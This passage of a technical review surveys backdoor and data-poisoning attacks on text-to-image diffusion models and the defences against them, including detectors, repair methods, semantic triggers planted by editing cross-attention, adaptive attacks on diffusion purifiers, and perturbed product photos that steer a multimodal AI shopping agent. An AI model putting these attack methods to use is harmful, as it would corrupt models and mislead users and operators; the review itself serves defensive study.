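Two later detectors use other signals. UFID typically generates four pictures per prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously similar. NaviT2I masks words in the prompt and measures how the model's internal activations change at the first denoising step. UFID needs only the finished pictures, but T2IShield and NaviT2I need access to the model's internals.

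### Backdoor Sentinel

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who can't see a service's weights. The provider has downloaded a public model, fine-tuned it on private data and deployed it without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The provider gives the auditor 500 clean prompts and logs of the noise that the model predicted at each step. These logs reveal less than the weights, but a competitor might still use them to copy the model. Wang and colleagues suggest processing the logs in a sealed computing environment, but they did not build or test one.

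The detector measures temporal noise consistency, or TNC, which is the average squared difference between the noise predictions at neighbouring timesteps:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_(t−1))

Despite the name, a high value means low consistency. With a normal prompt, the value follows a stable course from one picture to the next. A trigger diverts the picture towards the attacker's target, and the value jumps at some of the steps. The audit works as follows:

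1. Calculate TNC at each timestep for the 500 clean prompts.
2. Find the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for each timestep.
3. Set a limit of μ_t + k_t·σ_t. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least.
4. Flag a new prompt if its TNC exceeds the limit at any monitored timestep.

The audit monitors about 30 of the 50 steps, and one high value is enough to flag a prompt. A fixed limit of three standard deviations would therefore flag about 4% of clean prompts, even if the values were independent and followed a bell curve. A fixed limit of six would miss weaker anomalies early in the process, when normal variation is large, so the multiplier varies instead.

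The tests covered five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half of the prompts contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows detection accuracy. The T2IShield results are for CDA, the better of its two versions.

| Backdoor | Trigger and effect | T2IShield | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | An invisible character adds a patch to the picture | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
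| BadT2I, sentence | "I like this photo." adds a patch | 51.1% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | "Beautiful dog" produces a zebra | 49.1% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanBKD | A nonsense word produces a fixed picture | 72.4% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| PersonalBKD | A special tag turns a dog into a toy | 59.1% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| Average | | 56.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

The 11% improvement in the abstract is the 11-percentage-point gap between Backdoor Sentinel and NaviT2I. Monitoring many steps helps detect backdoors such as PersonalBKD, which hardly disturbs the early steps. NaviT2I examines only the first step.

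An average accuracy of 86% would still be a problem in a real service, where triggers are rare. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate, but if the errors were spread evenly over clean and triggered prompts, the method would flag about 1,400 of every 10,000 clean prompts. An auditor would probably have to treat a flag as a reason to look at the picture, not as proof. The method can also detect the poisoning only if someone submits the trigger during the audit.

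The team also tried to evade its own detector. Training a backdoored model to keep neighbouring noise predictions similar made detection harder, but noticeably reduced picture quality both with and without the trigger. The backdoor failed completely when it was restricted to the late steps that the audit ignores, because those steps only refine details.

The setting that controls how strongly the prompt guides the picture caused more trouble. Services often let users change it, which also changes the size of the noise predictions. Accuracy fell considerably when the clean baseline was made with a different value, so an auditor needs a separate baseline for each value.

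The results were weaker on some newer models, with an average accuracy of 78.5% on SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a quantity other than noise, so the team measured changes in the half-finished picture instead and reached 81.1% accuracy on the two BadT2I attacks.

### Repairing a model from one flagged prompt

The repair method needs one prompt that sets off the backdoor, but the provider doesn't have to know which words are the trigger:

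1. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, keeping the original wording intact and adding scenery or other details around it.
2. The backdoored model and a reference model each generate a picture for every version. The reference model must behave normally on these prompts.
3. The provider adds noise to both sets of pictures, using timesteps from the part of the process where the audit found anomalies.
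4. The provider fine-tunes the backdoored model to predict the noise in the reference pictures correctly, and to make different predictions for the reference and backdoored pictures.

The loss for the last step is

‖ε̂(x_ref) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε̂(x_ref), ε̂(x_bad))

where x_ref and x_bad are the noisy versions of the two pictures, and the cosine measures how closely the predictions point in the same direction. Fine-tuning takes 50 steps, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

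The next table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Here, FID compares pictures generated from clean prompts with those from a clean model, and lower is better.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
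| PersonalBKD | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.9 | 42.4 |

The abstract's claim that the method disables 98.5% of triggered samples is based on the 1.5% in the last row, but the attacks had already failed in about 15% of cases before the repair. The quality of normal pictures fell after the repair in three of the four cases, which the average FID doesn't show because quality improved greatly in the fourth.

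Restricting the repair to the anomalous timesteps appears worthwhile. Against the BadT2I sentence trigger, training on all timesteps took 200 steps to bring attack success below 1% and left the FID at 50.6.

In these tests, the reference model was a clean copy of the same generator, which is an unusually good example to learn from. The method also worked on SDXL with the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, and no attack succeeded more than 5.5% of the time afterwards. But each repair starts from a prompt that exposes one backdoor, so a model with several, like those Hydra produces, would probably need a flagged prompt for each.

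### When the trigger is a meaning

Masking or changing words works best when the trigger is a fixed word or phrase. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SemBD, a backdoor that is less vulnerable to this defence because it responds to a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user describes it.

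The attacker edits two matrices in the generator's cross-attention. These matrices convert the encoded prompt into keys, which determine where each word affects the picture, and values, which determine what it contributes. The attacker writes 11 descriptions of the trigger scene and adjusts the matrices until the descriptions produce the same keys and values as a target prompt does in a clean model. Because descriptions with the same meaning have similar encodings, the change carries over to new wordings.

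Without a further constraint, prompts describing only part of the scene would also trigger the backdoor. To prevent this, the attacker trains the edited model to process fragments of the trigger descriptions as the clean model does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the share of incomplete prompts that activated the backdoor from 78% to 3%. The attack succeeded on all 100 new descriptions of the full scene.

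Chen and colleagues then ran existing detectors on the triggered prompts. Their results for an unmodified model indicate roughly how many prompts each detector flags even when the model has not been poisoned.

| Detector | Flagged with SemBD | Flagged with an unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| T2IShield, FTT version | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| T2IShield, CDA version | 2.0% | 5.4% |

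Only the FTT version flagged clearly more prompts than it did with the unmodified model, and it still missed about three quarters of the attacks.

Much of this stealth comes from the choice of target. SemBD's target prompts contain several related objects, which spreads the model's attention across the picture. With a single-object target, the two versions of T2IShield caught 100% and 98% of triggered prompts, but their overall accuracy was only 80% and 88%. If half of the test prompts were clean, their false-alarm rates were about 39% and 22%.

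The study didn't test Backdoor Sentinel, but there is reason to doubt that it would detect SemBD well. SemBD makes the generator process the trigger as if it were an ordinary target prompt, so the noise predictions may change as smoothly as they would for that prompt. Backdoor Sentinel also had its lowest accuracy on EvilEdit, which edits keys and values as SemBD does.

Common repairs didn't work well either. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Pruning stopped it only when 50% of the model's weights were removed, by which point the FID had doubled from 23.8 to 47.5.

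SemBD has two drawbacks for an attacker. It requires direct access to the model's weights, and its trigger is less precise on SDXL. Prompts that left out the subject of the scene still activated the backdoor there 38% of the time, so ordinary users might trigger it by accident.

### Side effects without the trigger

Backdoors can also damage outputs for people who never use the trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026), Chen and Zhu examine Rickrolling, an attack that fine-tunes the text encoder, the part of the generator that converts prompts into numbers. They planted a backdoor meant to produce black-and-white pictures in response to a trigger character. Afterwards, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, could produce a colour picture.

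They measured this drift as one minus the cosine similarity between each prompt's encodings from the clean and backdoored encoders. A score of zero means that the direction of the encoding hasn't changed. With the black-and-white backdoor, the average drift was 9.4 times as high for prompts about black-and-white pictures as for neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that targeted blurry pictures and 1.5 for one that targeted dogs.

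Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to conflicting aims in the attacker's training, which is meant to pull triggered prompts towards the target concept while keeping clean prompts in place. This conflict distorts the encodings of related prompts. Standard quality tests can miss the damage because they average over many subjects, few of which are close to the target.

The pictures also matched their black-and-white prompts significantly less well than before. The dog backdoor caused no significant overall change (p = 0.83). A lighter attack that adds one new word and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged also caused little damage, so drift isn't a reliable sign of every backdoor.

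The paper argues that removing the trigger's effect, as T2IShield does, would leave the drift in place. This is plausible, because editing one word doesn't restore the encodings of other prompts, but the paper doesn't test it. A defender with a clean copy of the encoder could look for drift without knowing the trigger, but would have to check many styles and subjects because the target would also be unknown.

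### Tracing a copied picture back to its poison

*CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to find the poisoned pictures used in SilentBadDiffusion, the copyright attack described earlier. It starts with an infringing output and the captions that produced it.

For example, when the output contains the protected dragon with its silver helmet, one model finds the objects named in the captions and another cuts out their shapes to make masks. The masks limit the comparison to these objects, so a different background doesn't hide a poisoned picture of the helmet on a museum shelf. Guo and colleagues also found that generators memorise where an object appears in a picture, so matching positions are a useful clue.

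The method then uses data attribution, which estimates how much each training picture contributed to an output. During training, a picture z changes the model's weights by some amount Δθ(z). If f measures the similarity between the masked parts of z and the infringing output, the score is

score(z) = ∇f · Δθ(z)

where ∇f is the direction in which changing the weights would increase f. A high score means that training on z moved the model towards the copied feature. The defender flags pictures with a normalised score of at least 0.35.

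At this threshold, 69% to 89% of the flagged pictures were poisoned, but the method found only 54% to 60% of the poisoned pictures. At the rates for web pictures, it would find about 57 of the 100 poisoned pictures in a set of 1,000, miss 43 and wrongly flag seven or eight clean ones. The best existing attribution method without masks found about 48% of the poisoned pictures and raised more false alarms.

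Besides detecting the poison, Guo and colleagues retrain the model with a penalty for memorising the flagged features. With 10% poison among web pictures, detection alone cut the share of infringing outputs from 52% to 40%, the penalty alone cut it to 45%, and the two together cut it to 22%. The combined reduction is substantial, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one good copy.

The defender must also have the training set and already know of an infringing output. CopyrightShield is therefore better suited to investigating a complaint than to screening new data. The tests covered only SilentBadDiffusion on early versions of Stable Diffusion.

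### Why text denoisers don't clean a corpus

Adding noise to text is harder than adding it to pictures, because a word can't be shifted by a small amount as a pixel's brightness can. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by working with a classifier's hidden state, the numbers that represent a text inside the model. The defence makes ten copies of the hidden state, adds a little random noise to each, denoises them in five steps and averages the results. The classifier then uses the average to choose a label.

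DiffuseDef was tested on news topics, film reviews and deciding whether a passage answers a question. The attacks changed words or characters to fool the classifier while keeping the text's meaning similar. On news topics, they cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to between 10% and 27%, depending on the attack. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 45% to 57%. Adding DiffuseDef raised it to about 85%, and accuracy on clean text was 94.8%.

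MaskPure, also from 2024, changes the text itself. It hides random parts of the input, has a language model fill the gaps and then classifies the result. This can remove an unusual spelling or awkward synonym that an attacker inserted to fool the classifier.

These methods protect a trained classifier from altered inputs. DiffuseDef can't produce a clean training document because it outputs an averaged list of numbers, not text. Its encoder, classifier and denoiser would also have learned from any poison in their training data. MaskPure produces text, so a developer could in principle run it over a corpus. But it would also rewrite harmless documents, and it wouldn't reliably correct a fluent false statement. If a document says that a medicine is safe for infants and MaskPure masks the word "safe", both "safe" and "unsafe" may fit the gap.

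Research on diffusion defences for text is still limited. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 50 papers, only four of which present such defences. Three protect text classifiers and one protects a model that processes text and images.

### Checking captions and sources

Denoising leaves false captions in place, and the most direct way to detect them is to compare each caption with its picture. In Wu and colleagues' mislabelling experiment, such a filter worked well until the attacker optimised the perturbations against it. A service could make the filter harder to evade by purifying a copy of each picture before the comparison, since the attacker relied on a perturbation to raise the match score. The filter would still accept SilentBadDiffusion's pictures, because their captions are accurate.

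A logo detector can find visible branding, but it can't determine whether the user wanted it. Plausible edits are harder to catch, and the forgery detector in the rooster study missed nearly all of them. A service may therefore have to check the claim against other sources instead of inspecting the picture more closely.

Provenance records show where each file came from and who has changed it. Hashes can reveal swapped model weights as well as swapped images. A signed hash of a downloaded model would reveal a backdoor added after release, but not one added by the original publisher. There is little direct evidence of how much poisoning these records prevent, so the case for them rests mainly on how the attacks work.

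Provenance can also make an imperfect detector more useful. Suppose one account supplied ten poisoned pictures and CopyrightShield had a 57% chance of finding each. If the detections were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.43¹⁰, or less than one in 4,000. After even one detection, the developer could examine everything from that account, including the pictures the detector had missed. In response, an attacker could spread the pictures over many accounts, and a few false alarms could bring innocent contributors under suspicion.

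## Do diffusion defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

An attacker who knows about a purifier can search for perturbations that survive it. When Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, they ran adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Later researchers have put the figure for the same defence at about 46%, 41% and 17%. These figures are lower because the attacks had improved and some tests gave the attacker more knowledge or more attempts.

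### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

PGD and similar attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel value would affect the classifier's error. Software calculates it by working backwards from the error to the picture, multiplying the effects of the network's layers one at a time. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three ways a purifier interferes with this process.

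The first difficulty for an attacker is the length of the calculation, which can make the gradient too small or too large to use. DiffPure passes the picture repeatedly through a network with tens of layers, so the calculation runs through thousands of layers in total. If each layer multiplied the gradient by 0.99, only 0.004% of it would remain after 1,000 layers. If each layer multiplied it by 1.01, it would grow about 21,000-fold.

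Memory is another obstacle, because the software normally stores every layer's intermediate results to compute the gradient. Storing them for 100 denoising steps takes about 100 times as much memory as for one. Finally, the purifier draws fresh noise on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.

If an attack fails for one of these reasons, the defence looks robust even though a better attack would break it. Researchers call this gradient masking. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, found an extreme case while testing image compression as a defence. They put a compression network called Hyperprior in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked the pair with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy stayed at 78.7%, the same as without an attack. Replacing the gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, so the real gradients had been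 useless to the attacker. When they instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

### Better gradients

Many early evaluations used a shortcut called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). In its simplest form, the attack runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the picture unchanged. This takes little compute, but the gradient doesn't account for what the purifier does.

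Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the intermediate pictures by solving an equation backwards, so the software doesn't have to store them. The method is exact in theory, but its numerical solver introduces errors. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced it with a "surrogate process", which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, few enough for the software to calculate the gradient directly. This gradient is for a slightly different purifier, but it turned out to be much more useful for attacks.

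Kang and colleagues instead kept all the steps and saved memory by storing only the picture after each one. The other intermediate results are recalculated one step at a time as the gradient is computed backwards. They also gave the attack a second goal of pushing the half-cleaned pictures away from the corresponding pictures in the noising process. Because this goal applies in the middle of purification, its gradient passes back through fewer steps. They report that their attack, DiffAttack, reduced robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet, compared with earlier attacks. A moderate amount of noise gave the best protection, as Nie and colleagues had also found.

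Attackers usually handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Lee and Kim averaged 20 runs for each of 200 updates to the perturbation, or 4,000 purification runs for every picture attacked. That much computation may explain why weaker evaluations were common.

### DiffPure from 70.64% to 46%

Nie and colleagues combined their adjoint gradients with AutoAttack. Lee and Kim changed the gradients, the attack or both, but kept the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The 70.64% in the table is Nie and colleagues' figure, and the other three are Lee and Kim's.

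| Source of gradients | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Neither change was enough by itself. With poor gradients, averaging didn't help, and with good gradients, AutoAttack still missed many perturbations that PGD found. The figures come from two papers, so the comparison is approximate, but the 27.5-point drop within the PGD column is much too large for a difference in set-up to explain.

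Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP, which uses the original picture to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. ADP, an older method, fell from 66.91% to 33.48%. SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, appeared to raise the classifier's accuracy under attack from 53.69% to 57.76% when tested with the adjoint method. With direct gradients, the accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

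DiffPure did much better against attacks limited to an ℓ2 size of 0.5, with 79.45% robust accuracy, partly because these attacks are less than a third the size of one that changes every pixel value by 8/255.

The ADBM paper, which introduces a purifier trained partly on attacked pictures, later re-evaluated DiffPure and obtained 45.83%, according to Liu and Wei. Two groups thus arrived at nearly the same number, about 25 points below the original. At that level, DiffPure still protects a classifier that would otherwise get almost every attacked picture wrong, but more than half of the attacks succeed.

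Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which cleans the picture several times with gradually changing amounts of noise. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't design one for the new method. They attacked the purifier themselves in a small test with a limit of 8/255. About 72% of the attacks succeeded, leaving an accuracy of around 20%. A thorough test would take a lot of computing time, because the purifier needs more than an hour to process 100 pictures on a consumer graphics card.

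Measured robustness also depends on how long the attack runs. Räber and colleagues describe a compression network called CRDR as about as robust as diffusion purifiers and far faster, based on attacks of ten updates with a limit of 4/255. In their more extensive test, CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten updates to 19.2% after 400, so the claim that it matches diffusion is supported only for short attacks.

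### What if the attacker knows the random numbers?

A stricter test fixes the purifier's random numbers and gives them to the attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2025) reports 16.8% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 in this test. Liu and Wei obtained 23.7% with their own version, as described earlier, and 29.5% on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255.

These figures assume the attacker knows more than a real one would, but Liu and Wei argue that averaging understates the threat. An averaged attack finds a perturbation that works reasonably well against many purification runs, but the service uses only one run. They treat it as a transfer attack, meaning one prepared on a substitute for the real target.

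Liu and Wei use a geometric model to explain why this matters. For each picture and each set of random numbers, one direction of pixel change is the most harmful. A perturbation fools the classifier if its component in that direction exceeds a threshold, and changes in other directions have little effect. The successful directions therefore form a cap around the most harmful one. They checked this on 1,000 pictures by gradually turning random perturbations towards the harmful direction. Accuracy usually fell sharply at a certain angle, as the model predicts.

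The averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for the noise that the purifier actually used, so in the model only 17% of the perturbation's length counts. Averaging lowered robust accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3%, still far above the 23.7% with known noise. A service that keeps its random numbers secret should expect robust accuracy between 23.7% and 59.3%, and it will fall as attackers get better at approximating the best attack. Liu and Wei had no attacks with correlations between 0.2 and 1, so the shape of the decline in that range is a prediction.

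### Attackers who can try again

DiffHammer, a more recent attack, finds and targets the purification runs that are easiest to exploit. The paper also considers an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly. Since the purifier draws new noise each time, a picture that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez et al., 2025) uses DiffHammer to compare several purifiers on CIFAR-10. Its own method, also called FlowPure, replaces the diffusion model with a network that learns to move pictures along straight paths from one distribution to another. One version learns to turn pictures attacked with PGD into clean ones, and another starts from random noise, much as a diffusion model does. The table shows the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly. In the last column, a single error in ten attempts counts as a failure.

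| Purifier | Clean pictures | PGD, attacker unaware of purifier | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.04% | – | – |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| GDMP | 92.4% | 91.5% | 33.8% | 14.9% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 13.2% |
| FlowPure, PGD version | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, noise version | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 21.9% |

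The PGD version of FlowPure is the best defence in the table against an unaware attacker and the worst against an informed one. It adds no random noise, so the attacker can calculate exactly what it will do. The newer ADBM, which was designed to improve on DiffPure, also did worse than DiffPure under the DiffHammer attack.

On CIFAR-100, no purifier averaged more than 16.1%. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is practical against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the purifier. They consider adversarial training more effective in that setting, although it lowers clean accuracy.

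The figures for ten attempts need a different baseline, because purification noise can cause errors even without an attack. DiffPure labelled only 73.7% of clean pictures correctly in all ten attempts. Repeated attacks therefore reduced this figure from 73.7% to 17.7%, a smaller drop than one measured from the 90.0% for single attempts.

The same figures show that some pictures are much easier to attack than others. More than one in six attacked pictures got ten correct labels in a row. If every picture had a 40.6% chance of a correct label on each independent attempt, only about one in 8,000 would. Since some pictures get the correct label almost every time, others must get a wrong one almost every time. An attacker who can choose the pictures will choose the ones that are easier to attack.

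Collaert and colleagues nevertheless recommend judging purifiers mainly against attackers who don't know about them, since real attackers often interact with a system only briefly. This argument is reasonable for a small service that nobody has studied, but weaker for a large one, because the leading purifiers and their weights are public. The 89.1% for DiffPure applies only until an attacker guesses that the service uses it.

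### Pictures on web pages that AI agents read

The tests so far used small photographs and a classifier. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that looks at a web page and decides what to do, which is closer to a content service. They built the agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes both text and images. It had to find a requested product among five on a simulated shop page.

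The attacker controlled the photograph of one wrong product and perturbed it so that the agent would choose that product. Changes could reach 64/255, eight times the common limit, and were visible, but people could still recognise the products. The attacker prepared eight perturbations for each page and designed three of them to survive the resizing and compression that pictures usually undergo on the web. Without a defence, at least one of the eight succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

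The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. Lin and colleagues cut its denoising steps from 200 to four and applied it to overlapping tiles to keep the page at full resolution. An adaptive attacker then optimised the perturbation through each defence. The table shows how often the agent still chose the right product and how much each defence reduced accuracy on clean pages.

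| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, without denoising | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

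Diffusion clearly beat JPEG compression here, even against the informed attacker. This is stronger evidence for diffusion than the poisoning tests in which both defences stopped nearly everything. The last row suggests that a service could gain considerable protection by giving up about two more points of clean accuracy.

Lin and colleagues point out, however, that the accuracy figures under adaptive attack are upper limits. Their attack averaged only two purification runs for each of 60 updates, or 120 runs, compared with 4,000 in Lee and Kim's evaluation. On 20 pages, they extended the attack to 180 updates and added a fresh start, which lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the purifier with one noise level and 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. They didn't report the longer test for the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain figure in the table. With 60 pages,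 the margins of error are also wide. The margin for the 57.5% figure, for example, runs from 45% to 70%.

The purification takes only four denoising steps, so software can calculate exact gradients through it. Those results therefore depend less on the approximations that made earlier evaluations misleading.

Lin and colleagues also tested SSNI, which estimates from each picture how much noise to add and did well in the detection estimates given earlier. Against the unaware attacker, it kept 56.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. Its estimator treated broad, smooth perturbations as normal content, so it hardly increased the noise. This is another reason to doubt that a purifier can detect which pictures need more cleaning.

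For pictures that contain text, resolution mattered most. Many purifiers shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model expects. When the agent answered questions about text in photographs, purifying at this size lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points at full resolution. The full-resolution result required a vote among 20 purified copies of each picture. At 1.41 seconds per copy, making them one after another takes about 28 seconds on an H100 graphics card.

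### Tampering with the purifier itself

All of these attacks leave the purifier intact. An attacker might instead corrupt the diffusion model before the defender downloads it. Nie et al. and Hong et al. both used ready-made models, and most services would probably do the same.

*Watch the Watcher* (2024) presents a backdoor attack on diffusion models used as defences. The backdoored model purifies ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains the attacker's trigger, denoising shifts the image towards one that the classifier misclassifies. Because the purification itself produces the error, the attacker doesn't need to design a perturbation that survives it.

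A defender who measured only clean accuracy and robustness to known attacks could miss the backdoor, because none of the test pictures would contain the trigger. More thorough purification wouldn't help, since it would run more of the corrupted process. As with other downloaded models, checking the hash would not expose a backdoor the publisher had added.

A service could train its own purifier instead of downloading one, although the training pictures could contain poison. It could also run each picture through two purifiers from unrelated publishers and investigate when a classifier labels the results differently. A trigger for one purifier should have no special effect on the other, but the check would double the computation and add false alarms.

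### Poison made with diffusion models

Attackers can also use diffusion models to make the poison. Most clean-label attacks start with an ordinary photograph and perturb it, but some photographs work much better than others. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) presents a method for generating good starting points, in which the attacker steers the image towards the poisoning goal at each denoising step. The attacker can then perturb the finished image using an existing attack.

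A diffusion purifier may remove the faint perturbation but should largely preserve the generated picture beneath it, because that picture came from the same kind of model and already resembles what a denoiser would produce. How much of the attack would remain depends on how much of the harm comes from the picture. If most of it comes from the perturbation, purification should work about as well as it does on other poison.

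PCDM (2026) uses a diffusion model to produce poison for federated learning. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send the operator only the resulting changes to its weights. The operator never receives the training pictures, so it cannot purify them. Honest participants could purify their own data, but a malicious one would skip that step. Operators would therefore need defences that examine the submitted changes.

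### Do the adaptive tests apply to poisoning?

Most of the figures above concern adversarial examples, which attack a model that has already been trained. These figures apply fairly directly to a service that purifies uploads or fetched pages. A customer can resubmit an upload that failed, and an attack hidden in a photograph on a shop page has another chance to work each time an agent visits, because the service purifies the photograph again with fresh noise.

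A poisoner's task is harder than DiffHammer's. DiffHammer can calculate how each pixel affects the final answer, but a poisoner has to post the pictures before the victim has trained the model. The perturbation must survive purification and still teach the model the wrong thing. Calculating a gradient through an entire training run is even less practical than through a purifier, so poisoners already rely on approximations, and a purifier makes those less accurate.

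The poisoner also has to guess which purifier and noise level the developer will choose later. Liu and Wei found that even changing the random numbers greatly weakens an attack. Changing the model could weaken it more.

On the other hand, the poisoner doesn't need any particular picture to survive. Collaert and colleagues' figures for DiffPure give a rough idea of how much this matters. Purification left 10.0% of clean pictures and 10.9% of the unaware attacker's pictures with the wrong label, so fewer than one in 100 attacks made a difference. With DiffHammer, the informed attack, 59.4% had the wrong label, so about 49 in 100 attacks made a difference. If poison survived at the same rates and an attacker needed 50 working pictures, as in the earlier *Nightshade* example, the unaware attacker would have to post about 5,600 pictures and the informed one about 100.

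The real numbers would differ, because fooling a classifier once isn't the same as corrupting a generator during training. But the example shows why a robust accuracy of 40%, or even 80%, is little reassurance against poisoning. If the defence neutralises half of a poisoner's pictures, the poisoner can post twice as many.

Poisoners can also download the likely purifiers, clean each picture many times in private and post only those whose poison usually survives. The uneven results under DiffHammer suggest that this selection would work. Wu and colleagues selected pictures this way when they tested commercial captioners. The attacker may not need the victim's weights either. Lin and colleagues cite PureProof, a 2026 black-box attack on image-reading language models protected by DiffPure and GDMP.

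Training might help the attacker overcome the random noise that purification adds. A single adversarial example has to survive the noise added to it, but a model learns from many pictures. If purification leaves a weak trace of the same pattern in hundreds of them, each with different noise, the noise would tend to average out during training while the pattern remained. The broad, smooth poison that survived diffusion in the ECLIPSE experiments may have worked this way.

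Direct evidence is scarce. DiffPure's success against mislabelled pictures and the denoising results for poisoned classifiers both came from tests in which the attacker had not prepared for purification. The adaptive attack on ECLIPSE did not run the purifier while optimising the poison. AntiPure targeted a purifier and caused modest damage to the generator trained on the cleaned pictures, but the attack used the purifier's weights and was applied to small collections of faces.

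The adaptive results are therefore a poor estimate of how often poison would survive. The non-adaptive results don't reliably show how often a determined attacker would fail, and the history of DiffPure gives more reason to distrust them. DiffPure's measured robustness fell by about 25 points within a year or so, once other researchers put more effort into attacking it. Purifiers for training data have not yet faced a comparable effort.
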